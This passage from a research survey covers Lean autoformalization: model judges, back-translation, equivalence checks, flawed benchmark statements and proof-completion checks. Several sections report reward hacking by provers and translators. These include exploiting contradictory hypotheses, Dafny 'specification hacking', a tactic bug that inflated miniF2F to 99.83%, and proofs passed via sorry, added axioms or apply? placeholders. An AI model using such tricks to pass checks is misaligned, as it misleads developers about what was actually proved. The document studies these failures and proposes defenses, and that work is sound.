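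Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule, which accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Three blinded reviewers then graded 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. The rule matched the reviewers' majority verdict on 54 of them (91.5%), and the majority confirmed 44 of the 46 translations it accepted. LeanScorer, a judge that rates each premise and conclusion separately, matched the majority on 45 of the 59. Yu and colleagues, who built LeanScorer, had reported an F1 of 0.92 on their own set of Chinese exam problems, so good results on one collection don't reliably predict good results on another.

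Adding Gemini as a second judge made little difference, because it accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation, since different language models make correlated errors.

A rejection is also weaker evidence of a translation error when the translator is better than the judge. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements for each of two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% for its own single-attempt translations. A later review of the newer models' 54 rejected translations classed only 4 as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it partly reviewed its own work. The review also left out the accepted translations, so it can't show how many errors GPT-5.2 missed.

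Newer models still often fail to find every defect. Feng and colleagues built FaithAlign, a benchmark of 460 items in which experts linked each phrase of the informal text to the matching Lean code. GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items. It did so in 4.5% of the items with two or more defects, which implies about 71% for items with exactly one. These results matter more for repair than for filtering, because a judge needs to find only one defect to reject a statement, while a translator that fixes only the reported defects will often leave others in place.

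In a companion test, Feng and colleagues withheld the textbook context, which left some statements with several reasonable readings that led to different verdicts. The best model recognized only 28.2% of these cases as undecidable. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) also reports that a model judge caught obvious fabrication but missed subtler changes, such as an altered premise, though this finding rests on few cases.

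*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) uses a simpler measure alongside its check of axioms. This alignment score relies on SBERT, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. The score flags 15.2% of the items from DeepSeek's results on the miniF2F test set, which Yang and colleagues note is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts had found for ReForm, an earlier project.

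Matching totals don't show that the score flags the right statements. If experts object to 32 of 200 statements and a program flags 30 at random, the totals nearly match, but on average only about 5 of the flagged statements are among the 32. A score with an adjustable threshold can produce any total. The expert rate also varies, since Ospanov and colleagues objected to more than half of miniF2F. SBERT may also treat "positive integer" and "natural number" as near synonyms, although the difference between them made the divisor theorem vacuous. To treat the 15.2% as an error rate, Yang and colleagues would need to compare the flags with expert labels item by item.

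### Translating the statement back

In back-translation, one model turns the Lean statement into English and another compares the result with the original problem. Comparing two English texts is easier than comparing English with Lean, but the first model has to describe what the Lean code means. If it recognizes a famous problem, it may write out the familiar version instead, and the comparison can miss the fault in the Lean version.

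*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a large failure of back-translation. Herald's developers used it to measure their translator's accuracy and reported 97%, but a manual check gave 67%. In Yu and colleagues' tests, back-translation scored 27 F1 points below LeanScorer.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) also formalize the back-translated English. They then use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can all be true at once, to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If the versions disagree, a model identifies the first translation step that went wrong, and the system repairs that step and redoes the later ones, for up to three rounds. They tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

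Amrollahi and colleagues compared targeted repair with three baselines: no repair, repair of a randomly chosen step, and starting again from the beginning. Targeted repair reached agreement more often than any baseline when Claude made the diagnosis, even if GPT-5.2 did everything else. It had no such lead when GPT-5.2 also made the diagnosis.

They also found that rules failing the equivalence check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules passing it. But another language model, rather than human raters, measured the drift by comparing the original English with the back-translation. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that two formalizations can agree and both be wrong. In the divisor problem, "every positive integer" could become `∀ n : ℕ`, then "every natural number" in the back-translation, then `∀ n : ℕ` again. Disagreement doesn't prove that the first formalization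 is wrong either, because the error may have entered during back-translation.

### Proving that two formal statements agree

Where a trusted formal version already exists, it seems natural to ask for a proof that the candidate and the reference imply each other. This test accepts far too much:

```lean
theorem forward (h : Nat.Prime 5) : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  irrational_sqrt_two

theorem backward (h : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2)) : Nat.Prime 5 := by
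  norm_num
```

Both proofs are valid, and neither uses its hypothesis `h`. This works for any two theorems, since a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly. If the reference is true, a perfect prover would accept every true candidate, so the test would reject only false ones.

A useful test must therefore restrict the proof. BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) assumes one statement by closing it with `sorry`, then tries to derive the other with a limited set of tools. It checks that the proof mentions the assumption, then repeats the test in the other direction. The original procedure starts with `exact?`, a command that searches the library and the hypotheses for something that closes the goal, and then uses a language model limited to eleven tactics. Wu and colleagues use only `exact?`.

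*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Auguste Poiroux and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEq+, which replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies. It also introduced ProofNetVerif, a test set of 3,752 pairs of reference and candidate translations. Human annotators marked 1,142 of the candidates as faithful to the informal statement.

The restriction makes BEq miss many equivalent pairs. Zhang and colleagues applied BEq to 183 pairs of translations of the same statements, all accepted by their two judges. It proved 113 of the pairs equivalent, including 67 of the 137 that differed in more than superficial ways.

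BEq+ can also accept pairs that aren't equivalent. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) show in *SemantEq* that BEq+'s tactics sometimes prove the goal from the library alone, and that a proof can mention the assumption without needing it. BEq+ accepted 54 of the 100 non-equivalent pairs they assembled to expose such faults, so the result doesn't estimate how often these faults occur in general.

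SemantEq fixes in advance which steps may turn one statement into another:

- Logical rearrangement can turn "if A, then if B, then C" into "if A and B, then C".
- Rewriting uses an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, such as the fact that a − b = 0 exactly when a = b.
- A change of variables can turn "P(x) for every real x" into "P(y + 1) for every real y".
- Weakening can drop part of a conclusion or add a hypothesis.

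Weakening loses information, so SemantEq requires a chain of steps in each direction. Its programs inspect the finished proof term instead of the source text. One check reruns each step without the assumption and discards the proof if any still succeeds.

| Labels for 1,303 ProofNetVerif pairs | Method | Non-equivalent pairs accepted | Equivalent pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | BEq+ | 8 | 48.8% |
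| Published | SemantEq | 0 | 51.4% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 10 | 61.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq | 0 | 65.6% |

Li and colleagues revised the labels, changing 102 pairs from equivalent to non-equivalent. They reviewed 88 of these because their own programs had failed to prove the equivalence, which could inflate the share of equivalent pairs found. But SemantEq also leads under the published labels, so its lead doesn't depend on the revision.

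Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs. Under two of the four prompts, it produced compiling proofs in both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. Their auditing program rejected all of these pairs. With the best prompt, the program accepted 81.1% of the 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 65.4% for the search without a model. A stronger prover can therefore find more equivalent pairs without a change to the rule for accepting proofs.

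If the reference is wrong, BEq and SemantEq pass a candidate that copies the mistake and may fail a faithful one. When there is no reference, equivalence checks can still help by sorting several attempts into groups. Wu and colleagues took 16 translations of each problem from Kimina-Autoformalizer and picked one from the largest BEq group. Accuracy rose from 35.1% to 45.9% on a smaller version of FormalMATH, but only from 2.6% to 3.0% on CombiBench. Choosing from the largest group removes occasional mistakes, but not a mistake that the translator makes most of the time.

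### Having a person read it

A person who knows both the mathematics and Lean can in principle find any kind of error, but people disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of the translations. In one dispute, the Lean version stated that the map x ↦ (x, 1) is injective. It didn't mention that the map is a homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication, because Lean's type for the map already guarantees this. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it.

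Reviewers also need the surrounding text. Feng and colleagues' annotators had to collect the definitions and conventions each statement depended on, and four experts spent about eight person-months on the 460 items. A second annotator revised the work, and the final links overlapped with the first versions by 81.9%. That annotation is much more detailed than a yes-or-no verdict, but even quick reading takes a long time for a large training set. Peng and colleagues used their judge to build a corpus of 285,957 statements. At five minutes each, one person would need about twelve working years to read them.

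### Using a judge to select and train translations

The main objection to model judges is that they bring back the learned critic that the formal checker was supposed to replace. A translator that retries until the judge approves, or that trains on the judge's approval, may end up exploiting the judge's errors.

Repeated attempts alone can get a wrong translation accepted. Peng and colleagues' system tried each problem up to 200 times, stopping when a translation compiled and the judge accepted it. Across 500 problems, the share with an accepted translation rose from 12.6% after one attempt to 52.8% after 200. Each retry also gives a wrong translation another chance to pass, so false accepts build up on problems the translator can't get right, as they do for provers on hard theorems.

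Huang and colleagues similarly warn that the share of wrong statements a judge rejects can fall to 52.31% on miniF2F and 16.25% on ProofNet with eight attempts. These figures are the eighth powers of Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt rates, 92.22% and 79.68%, so they assume independent errors. Attempts at the same problem often share a fault, in which case the real decline would be smaller.

Selection with a judge can still help a great deal. In human checks on 50 problems, Peng and colleagues found 38% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's first attempts correct. Retrying until the code compiled raised this to 54%, and also requiring the judge's approval raised it to 84%.

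The large corpus appears less accurate. Reviewers accepted 73% of the sample from a contest forum that supplied about 70% of the statements, and weighting all the sources by size gives an average acceptance rate of roughly 77%. Peng and colleagues also ran a final filter with a stronger judge, which they expected to remove 74.7% of the remaining errors. If the reviewers saw the statements before that filter, the error rate in the released corpus could be closer to 7% than 23%.

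FormaRL uses the judge in its training reward. The translator receives 1 if its output compiles and the judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepts the meaning, and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues trained it on 859 informal problems without reference answers. The translator learned to produce the same simple, irrelevant statement every time when they removed the judge, and it copied the English problem into its answer when they removed the compiler.

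With both parts in place, the share of the translator's first attempts that Qwen2.5-7B accepted rose from 4.04% to 26.15% on ProofNet and from 2.4% to 9.6% on a harder set of textbook problems. But Qwen2.5-7B also accepted 68.0% of the wrong statements in the CriticLean test. DeepSeek-V3 gave the rewards, so a wrong statement that it accepted would raise the score only if Qwen2.5-7B accepted it too.

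Yu and colleagues' translator, Mathesis, has a second training stage that favours translations a prover managed to prove, among those that have passed the compiler and the judge. This discourages false statements. But a statement with contradictory hypotheses is easy to prove, so training will favour it if the judge misses the contradiction.

To confirm the objection, an experiment would have to show judged faithfulness rising during training while human ratings stayed flat. None of these studies tracked both. The closest result concerns the compiler. Zhang and colleagues gave a GPT-5.2 agent access to Lean's error messages, which produced most of its gain in translations that compiled. Nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the two-judge test. Overall, 87.2% of the agent's translations compiled and 57.7% passed the test, and human reviewers confirmed real errors in at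 least 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between them. The agent was repairing code without further training, but critics expect the same pattern when a model is trained against a judge. Herald's 97% and 67% show that a judge and a human check can differ widely, but not that training widened the gap.

Another way to meet the objection is to reward agreement with a human-written formal statement. Wu and colleagues trained StepFun-Formalizer with BEq as the reward, so the reinforcement learning stage had no model judge to exploit. The larger version matched the reference on 40.5% of the FormalMATH problems and 26.7% of ProverBench. This method needs trusted references, and any mistake in them becomes part of the training target. ProverBench has many faulty statements, so even a perfectly faithful translator wouldn't score 100% on it.

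A judge can also do harm by rejecting good translations, which matters more as translators improve. One output in Zhang and colleagues' study stated a theorem about contractible spaces using Mathlib's definitions. Every reviewer who scored it accepted it, but Gemini gave it 5 out of 10. A translator trained on such grades might learn to write its own definitions instead of using the library's, and it could make mistakes in them.

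## Training and searching on statements that may be wrong

Some faulty statements pass every test and reach the prover. The harm they do depends on who wrote them and which model is rewarded. People write the statements in most benchmarks, and the prover can't change them. The statements in a training corpus often come from a translation model, which isn't rewarded when the prover succeeds. In other systems, the rewarded model also writes the statement, conjecture or program specification, so the simplest way for it to get more reward is to write something easier to prove.

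### Fixed statements and benchmark scores

Proving a misformalized statement is still useful practice, because the prover has to find and combine library facts, a skill it can use on other theorems. But the proof inflates the prover's score, which counts the intended problem as solved.

The best-known example is `mathd_algebra_275`, the miniF2F problem in which the fourth root of 11 became 11 to the power 0. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that their prover solved 88.9% of the 244 test problems, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. They used an edition that the developers of Kimina-Prover, another Lean prover, had already revised, and they revised it further, but both teams missed this fault. In Rute's forum thread, Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved the theorem with `exfalso`, using the contradiction in the hypothesis, and that Kimina-Prover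 had not solved it. A score of 88.9% means 217 problems, so not counting this proof lowers it only to 88.5%.

Zhu suggested that the model "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning, but one proof is weak evidence for that. Zhu also noted that applying the simplification tactic `norm_num` once to the hypothesis proves the theorem, so a prover that routinely simplifies hypotheses would find the contradiction by accident. Legitimate proofs also use `exfalso`, for instance to dismiss an impossible case. A better test, which nobody in the thread ran, would compare the model before and after reinforcement learning on many vacuous theorems and on ordinary theorems of similar difficulty. If its success rate rose much more on the vacuous ones, the model probably learned the exploit in training.

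Rute had the same worry about ProverBench, where contradictory axioms make some problems trivial and may have inflated DeepSeek's results. This surprised him because the first DeepSeek-Prover paper had described tests for false and vacuous statements, which the team could have run on its own benchmark. Known errors can also stay in use for a long time. Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, had already fixed `mathd_algebra_275` in its own edition of miniF2F, but Rute said few people wanted that edition because Harmonic had changed how the problems were split.

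*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's open collection of 7,559 Lean statements and reports an audit of a test set of 100 known results. The auditors found 14 unfaithful statements, which they treat as a minimum. Seven are at least as hard as the intended versions, four are unprovable, and three are weaker than intended. The weaker three could inflate a score by at most three percentage points, but the two best systems are only two points apart. Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean scored 68%, and a development version of AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that can call AlphaProof, scored 66%.

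### How a translated corpus fills with easy errors

Provers need far more statements than people have written in Lean. Harmonic describes autoformalization as a way to turn textbooks, research papers and blog posts into training data. Ren and colleagues also added machine-translated problems to their training set.

An illustrative example shows how errors can build up in such a corpus. Suppose a translator produces 10,000 statements, of which 15% are wrong. A filter removes 90% of the wrong statements and 5% of the faithful ones. That leaves 150 wrong statements and 8,075 faithful ones, so 1.8% of the corpus is wrong. Suppose the prover can prove 60% of the wrong statements, because many are trivial or vacuous, but only 5% of the faithful ones. It then proves 90 wrong statements and about 404 faithful ones, so 18% of the proved statements are wrong.

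Keeping only the statements the prover proves multiplies the odds of an error by 60/5, or 12. This is the same e/(e + p) effect, applied to a whole corpus instead of a single problem. The filter still helps, because without it 68% of the proved statements would be wrong.

Ren and colleagues used expert iteration in the first stage of training. In each round, the prover attempts the hard problems it hasn't solved yet, and its accepted proofs join the training data. If the success rates in the example stayed the same, three rounds would look like this:

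| Round | Wrong statements proved | Faithful statements proved | Wrong share of this round | Wrong share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 404 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 36 | 384 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 14 | 364 | 4% | 11% |

The prover proves the wrong statements first, so their share of the data is largest when the prover has the fewest proofs to learn from. The result depends heavily on the assumed 60%. If half of the 150 wrong statements were false, and therefore unprovable, their share in the first round would be 10%.

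For reinforcement learning, by contrast, Ren and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per theorem and used only theorems that were challenging but solvable. If all 32 attempts succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so an obvious contradiction in a statement does little harm. But if only 4 succeed, each by finding a contradiction, those four each get a weight of +7/8. Statements with well-hidden faults are therefore the most likely to teach a prover to look for contradictions, and a filter is also more likely to miss them. Ren and colleagues then trained a smaller model on attempts that the large model had made during this stage. If the large model had learned to look for contradictions, the smaller one could learn to do so by imitation.

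Even so, the harm to the prover's skill is probably modest. Every accepted proof is valid, and looking for a contradiction is a legitimate technique that usually fails quickly on a sound statement. Wu and colleagues found that their translator performed about as well without the filter for oversimplified and contradictory statements, although it needed more training data. This evidence is indirect because they were training a translator, not a prover. The more likely harms are wasted training time and developers mistaking a rising success rate for growing ability.

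AlphaProof's training also relied on machine-translated statements. Google DeepMind had the system look for both a proof and a disproof of each one, so it could learn from a false statement instead of using all its allotted compute trying to prove it.

Disproofs can also bring easy rewards, because one edge case can refute a statement about all numbers. In one problem on his list, the mathematician Ben Green considers two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. He asks whether some member of the first set plus some member of the second must be composite. Green meant large N, but an early Lean version in Formal Conjectures covered every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1 both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. This refutes the Lean version but doesn't answer Green's question.

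Attempting disproofs doesn't expose every false statement. AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 audited statements in any of its runs, although four were unprovable.

### Searching for solutions to open problems

Real successes on open problems are rare, so a few faulty statements can account for many of the apparent successes. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted. If 2% of the 353 statements had been wrong and easy to prove, they would have produced about 7 false successes alongside the 9 real ones.

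The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run provers on their collection and inspect any claimed result on an open conjecture by hand. When they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misformalizations, and they have fixed 291 so far. In 83% of these, the translator had misrepresented the problem or overlooked how Lean treats a type or an operation. In 16, the error was already in the informal source.

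One source error concerns Erdős Problem 918, which asks whether a certain infinite graph exists. Every subgraph with ℵ₁ vertices must have chromatic number at most ℵ₀. Here ℵ₀ and ℵ₁ are the smallest and second-smallest infinite sizes, and the chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give neighbouring vertices different colours. A later paper by Erdős omits "at most", so the chromatic number must be exactly ℵ₀. This is impossible if a subgraph may omit edges, because ℵ₁ vertices with no edges between them need only one colour. AlphaProof also found a trivial solution for the stricter reading, in which a subgraph keeps all the edges between its vertices.

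Erdős Problem 124 is a more public example. In late November 2025, news spread that Aristotle had proved it in Lean. In Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard said that someone familiar with the Erdős problems should confirm the statement before anyone got excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The harder version is in a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three co-authors, and the easier one is in two problem collections from 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier version, which Bloom compared to a competition problem. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down incorrectly.

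The easier version was Erdős's own wording, so Aristotle hadn't weakened the problem. The Lean statement also had an extra hypothesis that nobody had intended, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Anyone can confirm that a proof doesn't need a hypothesis by deleting the hypothesis and running Lean again.

Another early result, Aristotle's proof of Problem 480, had less value. The mathematician John Baez noted that the proof was trivial and exploited an error in the formal statement, which put a condition on m that should have been on n. Harmonic said on its news page at the time that Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems". The maintainers give Problem 728, which Tan lists among Aristotle's successes, as an example of a source whose wording doesn't match what its author intended. Anyone who reports a solution to such a problem needs to specify which wording they proved.

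Some later projects disclose these choices. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight statements from Formal Conjectures, two of them proved only after the researchers corrected the Lean versions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures. The Lean statements for 50 of them come from Formal Conjectures, and the other 18 come from the researchers' own translation pipeline. Where Formal Conjectures had several versions of a problem, one researcher picked the version that best represented it.

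*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general language models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences that a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them. Adamczewski did not recheck the translations and expects that some are wrong and easier to settle than the real conjectures. People had reviewed the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus settled earlier and found no misformalizations, but at least 103 of Opus's 147 are outside that group. If 5% of the 492 statements were wrong and Opus settled all of the wrong ones, they would make up about 25 of its 147 successes, or 17%.

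Adamczewski argues that such errors probably don't strongly favour one language model over another, so the benchmark can still compare them. That seems reasonable for models with similar training, but on `mathd_algebra_275` DeepSeek's prover used the contradiction and Kimina's didn't.

The safest claims use a statement that someone published before the solution existed. In 2026, formal proofs using existing statements from the Formal Conjectures collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also uses the collection's statement, with changes only to imports, labels and notation. These statements could still contain mistakes, but the solver had no chance to make the problem easier.

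### When the solver writes part of the statement

If a model may write both the theorem and its proof, it can earn the reward by proving something else. Suppose someone asks it to state and prove the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2. The following Lean code passes:

```lean
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ p.Prime :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
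```

The statement leaves out the condition on p + 2, so it is just Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which is already in Mathlib. Training can encourage such omissions even when they start as accidents, because attempts that drop a condition succeed more often and training reinforces them. The translator that Huang and colleagues rewarded only for producing output that compiled was an extreme case.

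Even a small part of the statement can be enough. Suppose a problem asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 and lets the solver fill in the right-hand side of an equation:

```lean
example : 1 / 2 * 2 = (0 : ℕ) := by norm_num
example : 1 / 2 * 2 = (1 : ℚ) := by norm_num
```

Both proofs pass because Lean infers the type of the numbers on the left from the type of the answer. With natural numbers, 1/2 rounds down to 0. Formal Conjectures prevents this by declaring the type of the answer separately, before the solver supplies a value.

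A simple safeguard is to have someone other than the solver write the final statement. For Erdős Problem 367, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the Lean proof but wrote the final statement himself "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. The whole process took him two to three hours.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) applies the same idea to longer proofs. Its agents receive a research paper and a separate file of target statements. In tests on two papers about Erdős problems, they proved 302 lemmas and theorems, including seven target theorems. The agents can write their own lemmas safely, because a lemma that is too weak won't help them prove the target. Definitions need more care, because an agent that supplies a definition used in the target can change what the target means without editing its text.

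Some systems have a model invent new theorems for practice. Ren and colleagues cite work by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma that generates conjectures close to existing theorems and within the prover's reach. An invented conjecture can't be a mistranslation, because it has no informal original, but it can be worthless. If the reward depends only on whether the prover succeeds, the model does best by inventing trivial conjectures. Rewarding conjectures that are provable but difficult prevents this, but it may favour conjectures whose hypotheses contain a well-hidden contradiction, since the prover's low success rate makes them look difficult.

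### Weak program specifications

The same problems arise when a model writes verified programs. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification's `requires` clauses describe the allowed inputs, and its `ensures` clauses describe what the result must satisfy. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the `ensures` clauses for every allowed input. Verus provides similar clauses for Rust programs.

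Tan trained a language model to write Dafny programs and rewarded it according to the verifier's result. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan's abstract gives these figures as 2.2% and 58.1%, but they aren't the shares of programs that passed, because a program that compiled and failed verification earned partial credit. Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out tasks that the training program had logged throughout the run. One of them, about packing cowbells, had this specification and answer, shown here with different names:

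```dafny
method PackCowbells(n: int, k: int, sizes: seq<int>)
    returns (answer: int)
    requires ValidInput(n, k, sizes)
    ensures answer >= 0
{
    answer := 0;
}
```

The specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes. Tan calls this specification hacking.

In another task, the model had to calculate the area left on a farm. The specification included a helper function with the complete formula, and the model's program called it. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, but the program returns the right answer, so it is not a false accept like the cowbell program, though it is poor training for writing algorithms. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from either kind of program.

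Lean specifications can be weak in the same way. This "sorting" function throws away its input:

```lean
def badSort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_sorted (l : List Nat) :
    (badSort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem only requires the output to be in order, which an empty list always is. A proper specification would also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, `(badSort l).Perm l`, and `badSort` would fail it.

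Specifications can be vacuous too. If a `requires` clause contains both n > 0 and n < 0, no input satisfies it and the verifier accepts any result. As with theorems, the remedy is to give an input that satisfies the conditions.

Tan responded by filtering the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the informal description and leakage of the solution, and 1,149 passed. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS, the source of the first training set, passed. On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from hacking, because the filter also removed easy tasks.

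In a later run, Tan gave a larger model the verifier's error messages and up to four attempts. The model also lost reward for changing a specification or bypassing verification, though this penalty has no effect on a specification that was weak to begin with. The model solved 5.4% of held-out tasks before training and 31.1% after. Tan's abstract reports a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% matches the smaller model's final single-attempt reward, so the comparison mixes the effects of training, model size and extra attempts.

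Two earlier systems test the specification more directly. Clover, designed for Dafny, checks whether a program, its English description and its formal specification agree. In one check, a language model writes a new program from the specification alone, and Clover compares it with the original. A model given only `answer >= 0` could not reconstruct a program for packing cowbells. AlphaVerus, which translates verified programs into Verus, has a model try to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, and discards the specification if the model succeeds. Both methods depend on language models, which can miss weaknesses. Ordinary test cases are easy to add and also help, since a program that always returns 0 fails any test with a nonzero answer.

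## Deciding when a proof counts as complete

Even when the formal statement is right, the harness has to determine whether an attempt has proved it. Lean gives several signs of success that are easy to confuse. While the tactics run, Lean keeps a list of open goals, and when the list is empty the editor shows "No goals". The elaborator then assembles a proof term and passes it to the kernel. If the kernel accepts the term, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, its record of everything defined and proved so far. Lean also prints errors, warnings and other messages during this process. Some harnesses check only these messages, often through a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a program that runs Lean code and returns whatever Lean prints.

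Neither an empty goal list nor an absence of errors shows that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem. The goal list is empty when tactics have marked every goal as closed, but a faulty tactic can mark a goal as closed without proving it. An absence of errors means only that Lean didn't print any.

### A score of 99.83% from invalid proofs

In September 2025, Gittis (2025), in *Potential tactic bug*, told the Lean forum about a prover that had improved gradually over many rounds of training and then shot up to 99.83% on miniF2F. All the proofs used the same bug. (The figure doesn't match a whole number of miniF2F's 488 problems, since 487 would be 99.80%, so it may be an average over several attempts.)

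The proof Gittis posted ignored the contest problem. It replaced the goal with `False` and then tried to prove 2 < 2, which would follow if some number b satisfied both 2 < b and b ≤ 2. No such number exists, but the proof left b unspecified, and two tactics filled it in separately. One used 3 and proved 2 < 3, and the other used 0 and proved 0 ≤ 2. Each tactic closed its own goal, so Lean showed "No goals". The kernel then rejected the assembled term because its two halves used different values of b.

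Lean reported the kernel's error next to the theorem's name at the top. But Gittis had always checked proofs by placing the cursor after the last tactic, where the editor shows only the state of the goals. The training harness seems to have relied on the goal state too, though Gittis didn't describe its code.

The trick doesn't use the original goal, so it works on any theorem. Another forum member, Edward van de Meent, suggested changes to the tactics that would block it. Those changes would fix one bug, whereas a harness that accepts a proof only after the kernel does also rejects proofs that exploit similar bugs in other tactics.

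### Proofs that depend on something unproved

The kernel can also accept a proof that depends on something nobody has proved:

```lean
theorem helper (n : ℕ) : n + 1 = n := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 5 + 1 = 5 := helper 5
```

Lean accepts both theorems, although both are false. It warns about the placeholder in `helper` but not about `main_result`, which contains no placeholder of its own. In VS Code, a blue double check mark beside a theorem means the kernel has accepted its proof. Lean's manual warns that the mark appears even if the theorem depends on an unfinished one.

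Lean gives a warning for `sorry`, not an error, because people use it all the time in unfinished work. A harness that rejects only errors will therefore reward proofs that contain it. Some checking services also report such problems as warnings. In 2026, Axiom Math's service, AXLE, began to report both placeholders and added axioms as warnings instead of errors, so a program that counts only its errors would miss them.

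Rejecting warnings as well is safer but still not reliable. In *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, Wieser (2025) gave an example in which Lean warned about only the first of two unfinished theorems, probably because, with that setting disabled, the second theorem reused a hidden helper that Lean had created for the first.

Some tactics insert a placeholder themselves. For example, `apply?` searches the library for theorems that might help with the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them closes the goal, `apply?` closes it with a placeholder, which spares the user an extra error about a goal they are still working on. In a forum thread about Ren and colleagues' prover, Thomas Zhu proposed that `apply?` stop doing this. The mathematician Patrick Massot objected that Lean shouldn't become less pleasant for humans for the sake of AI agents, and suggested an optional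 setting for the agents. Zhu answered that the change would help people as well as language models.

If a prover may include its own declarations in an attempt, it can declare an axiom and cite it. Jason Rute recalled in the thread that his team had run into an axiom of `False` in earlier work on the prover Graph2Tac because they hadn't checked for one. A prover doesn't need to add an axiom if the problem file already contains one, as many ProverBench files do. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend banning axioms from problem files and everything they import.

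Other proof tools have similar features. In Rocq, `Admitted` ends an unfinished proof and turns its statement into an axiom. Dafny and Verus have `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. If a program assumes `false` at the start, the verifier reports no errors, whatever the specification.

| Device | A check that misses it | A check that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics that close goals wrongly | "No goals" after the last tactic | The kernel's error at the theorem's name |
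| `sorry` in the proof | Counting errors but not warnings | Axiom listing, which includes `sorryAx` |
| `sorry` in a theorem that the proof uses | The double check mark | Axiom listing, which includes `sorryAx` |
| Placeholder inserted by `apply?` | Searching the source for `sorry` | Axiom listing, which includes `sorryAx` |
| Theorem that Lean silently dropped | Building the file | Looking the theorem up by name |
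| Added axiom | Building the file | Axiom listing, which includes an unfamiliar name |
| Native evaluation | Searching the axiom listing for the old name | Permitting only three named axioms |
| Rocq's `Admitted` | Compiling the file | `Print Assumptions` |
| Dafny's `assume` | The verifier's error count | `dafny audit` |
| Verus's `assume` | The verifier's error count | Searching the source for `assume` and `admit` |

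### What the axiom listing shows

Lean's command `#print axioms` starts from a theorem's statement and proof term, recursively looks up every definition and theorem they mention, and prints each axiom it reaches. For `main_result` it prints `sorryAx`, because the search passes through `helper`.

A harness should check the axioms a proof depends on against a fixed list of permitted names: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A rule that allows "standard axioms" is too loose if it follows Lean's manual, which lists seven standard axioms, including `sorryAx`.

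Lean now creates a new axiom for each theorem that uses native evaluation, so native evaluation no longer appears under a fixed name in the axiom listing. For a theorem called `flt`, the listing shows `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. Nobody can predict all these names, so a list of forbidden names won't work.

If the theorem is missing from the environment, the command makes Lean print "unknown constant" instead of a list of axioms. A harness that only searches this output for `sorryAx` won't find it and may accept the proof. Rute therefore proposed in the thread that a proof should pass only if Lean prints the axioms and the list contains none besides the permitted three.

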